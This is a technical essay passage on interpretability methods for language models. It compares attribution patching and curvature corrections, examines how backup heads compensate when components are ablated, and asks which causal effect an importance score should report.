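For the quadratic responder, the score clearly flags the estimate as unreliable, and one step corrects it. For the threshold responder, the curvature at the start is zero, so the estimate stays five times too large and its score is as good as the linear responder's. Five steps help only because they measure the slope again beyond the threshold, since every curvature term is still zero. With 25 points or steps, both methods reach −0.232.

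A sharp threshold breaks the paper's assumption that curvature varies at a limited rate. The softmax and activation functions in the models it studies are smooth, so the assumption holds for them, but the limit can be too high to be useful. Suppose patching a head removes 5 from the metric, and a backup head contributes 10 times its attention weight to the relevant name. The patch raises that weight from 0.01 to 0.5, so the backup restores 4.9 and the total effect is −0.1. Attribution patching gives −4.54 and one curvature step gives −3.52. The score is 0.23, below the threshold of 0.3, so the procedure would keep the attribution patching estimate.

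The paper also tests its limit on the remainder directly, estimating L₃ from the curvature at three points along each patch. The actual error stayed within the resulting limit for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A limit computed from the true L₃ would always hold, so the other cases involve changes in curvature that three points were too few to detect. In GPT-2, these cases were concentrated in the first layer.

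### Is most of the error downstream?

The paper's main evidence that most of the error arises in later layers is that the curvature of the whole network was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

That comparison leaves out a factor. If a neuron has input z and output f(z), the chain rule gives the curvature of the metric with respect to z as

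F″ · f′(z)² + F′ · f″(z)

where F′ and F″ are the slope and curvature of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The local contribution is therefore F′ · f″(z), but the paper used f″(z) by itself. F′ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising even if the local term matters a great deal.

The paper's results suggest that most of the error in estimates for neuron inputs comes from approximating the activation function. Only estimates based on a neuron's input have to approximate it. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%. For attention heads, the paper patches the head's output before a purely linear step, so all of the error must come from later layers.

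Even there, "later layers" is a broader category than self-repair, and the experiments don't measure direct effects or check which later components respond. The correction more than doubled the estimate for head 4.11, whereas accounting for missed compensation should usually shrink an estimate. The appendix also swaps the roles of two important heads, calling 10.7 a name mover and 9.9 a negative name mover, so it is a poor guide to compensation in this circuit.

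The comparisons with other corrections are also weak. The main table omits AtP*, which the paper attributes to a difference in granularity. A smaller test in the appendix includes it, using 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. The median error for heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with one curvature step. But the test used the paper's own implementation of AtP*, and the paper describes GradDrop as suppressing components whose "activation region changes", not as dropping each layer in turn. The test also used head outputs, which AtP*'s query-key fix doesn't address.

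GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in the main comparison. GIM estimates the joint effect of interacting parts, so a poor score on single heads is expected, and according to the paper, the result doesn't count against GIM's intended use.

### What the correction costs

The paper reports that one curvature step takes about three times as long as attribution patching. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds for all components together. According to the appendix, the method is this fast because it computes a single Hessian-vector product for all components at once and reads off each component's part.

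But a shared product includes interactions between components as well as each component's own curvature. In the example where either head A or head B is enough, patching A alone has no effect, and A's own curvature is zero. Because the shared product moves both heads, it includes their interaction and gives A a correction of −0.5, the same value as averaging with both heads moving. Getting the correction for A alone requires a separate second backward pass for each component. The *MIB* results do use an isolated score for each edge.

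The reliability score and the correction require the same product. Once a researcher has computed R for a component, the corrected estimate takes one addition, so correcting only the flagged components saves almost nothing. The paper reports that selective correction on IOI in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, but this saving requires the scores to be already available.

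The score could still help decide where to use more compute. For a flagged head, though, a separate Hessian-vector product takes more compute than patching the head.

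## Which effect an importance score should report

When attribution patching misses the response of a silent backup, that is an error against the total effect. It would not be an error if the score's purpose were to show which components produced the answer in the ordinary run. Researchers disagree about which of these an importance score should measure. The head from the opening example contributes 5 to the metric, and its backup restores 3 once the head is gone. Three reasonable measures of their importance give different numbers:

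| What the score measures | Head | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Removing this component alone | −2 | 0 |
| Removing it while the other keeps its clean output | −5 | 0 |
| Removing it once the other is gone | −5 | −3 |

Kramár and colleagues defend the first measure, and Edin and colleagues defend something close to the second. *Conditional Co-Ablation* argues that a circuit also needs the components that only the third measure reveals.

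### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies philosophers' extensive work on spare causes to neural networks. Activation patching relies on a test that David Lewis formalised in 1973, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Overdetermination and preemption are both problems for this test. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as two routes that could each have produced the outcome, where one operates and prevents the other from operating. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by this test the breaking does not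 depend on her throw.

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that ablating components one at a time would find the active component but not its backup. That is true only when the backup does a worse job than the active component. If the backup does the job equally well, ablating the active component doesn't change the output, and the search misses both.

In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so removing one has a measurable effect. Edin and colleagues later found attention patterns in which several positions supply nearly the same value. These patterns are a good candidate for such a case, although the redundancy is between positions within one head.

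A stricter test, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, handles preemption well. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the definition allows an investigator to hold some other variables at their actual values and then change the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause and his was not.

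If the throws are simultaneous, changing the other throw while holding Billy's fixed doesn't save the bottle. Only changing both throws does, so the definition counts the pair as the cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) discusses arsonists who each drop a match that could have started the fire alone, and counts each of them as a cause.

The direct effect is a special case of this procedure in which the experimenter holds every later component at its clean output. The definition also permits holding only some of them, which matters for components early in the model.

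Philosophy won't settle which effect a score should report, though. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports wide agreement that no single definition of "cause" can fit every case, even though people's intuitions agree about many individual cases.

### The case for the total effect

Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the effect on the output of intervening on it. They give two reasons for not using the direct effect instead. The direct effect already takes little compute to calculate for every component, and it misses components that contribute only through others, such as the Duplicate Token heads in IOI. The low compute is a good reason not to build a fast approximation to the direct effect, but it is irrelevant to whether the direct effect is the right measure. The second reason is much stronger, because a method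 that scores every component before the last token position at zero can't find most circuits.

One objection to the total effect is that it ranks a component low if other components compensate when it is patched, even though it contributed to the original output. Kramár and colleagues concede that one could count such components as additional false negatives, which their evaluation would not detect.

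For example, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs whose corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names. Corrupting head 9.9, a Name Mover, in the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.294, ranking it 12th among the heads. Restoring the same head in the corrupted run raised it by 2.575, the largest effect of any head.

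Both numbers are total effects, since every later layer recomputes in both experiments. A total-effect score therefore also depends on the direction and the corrupted prompt the researcher chooses. In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked the heads very similarly when the corrupted prompt swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.919), but much less similarly when it used three unrelated names (0.509). In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

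Switching to denoising doesn't solve the problem in every case either. Nine heads in the IOI circuit detect the repeated name or pass on information about it at an early stage. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring just one of these heads has almost no effect.

Mueller thinks the speed of a search based on the total effect doesn't justify missing even a few components, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss those kinds systematically. A defender of the total effect could reply that a partly compensated head still gets some score. But researchers usually turn scores into a circuit by applying a cut-off, and a cut-off at the top ten heads would exclude head 9.9.

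The total effect is still correct as a measurement. A small total effect shows that the model can work without a component, but the component may still have played a role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this last point about interventions in general.

### Credit for what was already active

Edin and colleagues base importance on responsibility. In an analogy they take from Judea Pearl, two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time, and either shot would have killed him. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, but both are responsible. By the same reasoning, a component that contributed to the output deserves credit even if the rest of the model would have compensated for its removal.

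They don't extend this credit to a component that starts to contribute only after an ablation. Suppose Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer if the assassination attempt had failed. Cancer still wouldn't be a cause of his actual death. Likewise, a backup component that is silent in the intact model should get no credit for that model's output.

The rule requires a line between active and inactive components, but real backups don't fall neatly on one side. Some of the documented backup heads in IOI already support the correct name before the Name Movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Head 10.2 behaved more like a true backup, with an effect that grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers were gone. Head 11.2's effect changed from −0.36, which counted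 against the correct name, to 0.24. A defender of the rule can answer that credit may also come in degrees, so the backup heads should get credit for the support they gave but not for the extra support they would give if the Name Movers were removed.

It is less clear how to turn shared responsibility into a score. If each soldier gets full responsibility for the one death, their scores add up to two deaths. If they split it, each gets half, as each head does under EAP-IG when either head alone is enough. Neither score predicts the effect of one soldier not firing, which is zero because the other soldier's shot would still kill the victim.

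Erasure is a harder case. In the earlier toy model, a later component always subtracts whatever the first one wrote. Both are active in the ordinary run, and the rule as stated would credit both. Mueller discusses an example with the same structure from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder kept the hiker alive, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, the output is the same with or without the first component.

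A component with a perfect backup has the same direct and total effects as the erased component, even though the first supplied the answer and the second contributed nothing to it. Knowing both effects is therefore not enough to assign responsibility. The researcher also has to know whether the compensation was already happening in the ordinary run.

### Counting the silent backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from how researchers test circuits, which are claims about how a model produces a behaviour. Researchers usually remove parts and check whether the claim still holds. In the opening example, a circuit that contains only the main head implies that removing it takes the metric from 5 to 0, but the metric only falls to 3. The circuit correctly explains the intact model but wrongly predicts what happens when the head is removed. The paper concludes that an explanation of a self-repairing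 model has to include how responsibility moves when the main circuit fails.

Edin and colleagues' example raises an immediate objection, because the cancer played no part in what happened in Sarajevo. There is also no obvious place to stop, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads and each set could have its own backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids the second problem by having the researcher specify which set is removed, then looking for components that become important without it. This also greatly weakens the first objection. Edin and colleagues want to know what produced an output, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for what would produce it after a particular failure. The two positions conflict only if a single score has to measure both.

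### Explaining one output

The best measure for explaining why a model gave a particular answer is a component's effect when its silent backups are held at their clean outputs and the components that ordinarily carry its influence to the answer are free to respond. For a Name Mover, this is close to the direct effect. A Duplicate Token head influences the answer through later heads, and the measure still includes that influence because only the backups are held fixed.

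Researchers can reasonably treat active suppression in two ways, and the choice can greatly change the result. In Gupta and colleagues' freezing experiment on Pythia-410M, freezing only the backup heads gives a fall of 0.08 logits, while freezing the suppressing heads too gives 0.73. The first figure suits someone who sees lapsed suppression as part of the ordinary process, like the hiker's ducking, and the second suits someone who sees it as a distortion caused by the experiment. Researchers should state which responses their explanation holds fixed.

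Attribution patching sometimes gives a good answer here because it misses a backup. It then gives the main head full credit for its contribution to the actual output, and the estimate of zero for the erased component also seems right. But this is luck, because a backup that responds linearly lowers the main head's estimate, and two redundant components that are both fully active can each get an estimate of zero.

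Some explanations need a different metric. Mueller re-examined a published circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. It contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit explained how that feature arose. Using the feature's own activation as the metric, Mueller found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. A component can be essential to an intermediate step like this and still have little effect on the final output.

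### Predicting an ablation

The total effect is the right target for predicting the result of an ablation, as long as it is measured with that same ablation. The direct effect would overestimate the fall whenever later components compensate.

For several components at once, the total effects of the individual components are not enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the general rule, which for two components A and B is

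joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + interaction.

In the opening example, the interaction of −3 makes up most of the joint effect. With more components, every pair and every larger group has its own interaction term.

These terms can be large. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is corrupted, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. No single score for them, direct or total, can predict both results. The researcher has to measure the joint ablation and consider silent backups as candidates for it.

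### Choosing what to edit

After an edit to a model's weights, the rest of the model responds to the change on every prompt. This favours reporting the total effect, averaged over the prompts on which the edit has to work. Mueller likewise suggests that for editing or pruning it may be enough to consider components that measurably change the output, whereas predicting how a model will generalise also requires considering some of the components behind its intermediate steps.

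Which effect to report also depends on the kind of edit. Someone who prunes a model to make it smaller needs the joint total effect of everything removed to be small, because two redundant heads can each have zero effect individually even when removing both would damage the model. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour needs a set of components with a large joint effect, including the backups, or the behaviour will partly return. Someone who wants to add or strengthen a behaviour needs to measure the effect of putting a high activation into a normally inactive component. Mueller recommends running this test alongside ablation whatever the edit, since it can reveal causes that ablation misses.

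Even the right total effect may be a poor guide to where an edit will work best. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the locations identified by causal tests are not the best places to update a model's parameters. Mueller asks whether missed redundant causes could be part of the reason. Until someone shows that they are, a researcher should use importance scores to choose which edits to try, then measure each edit's effect.
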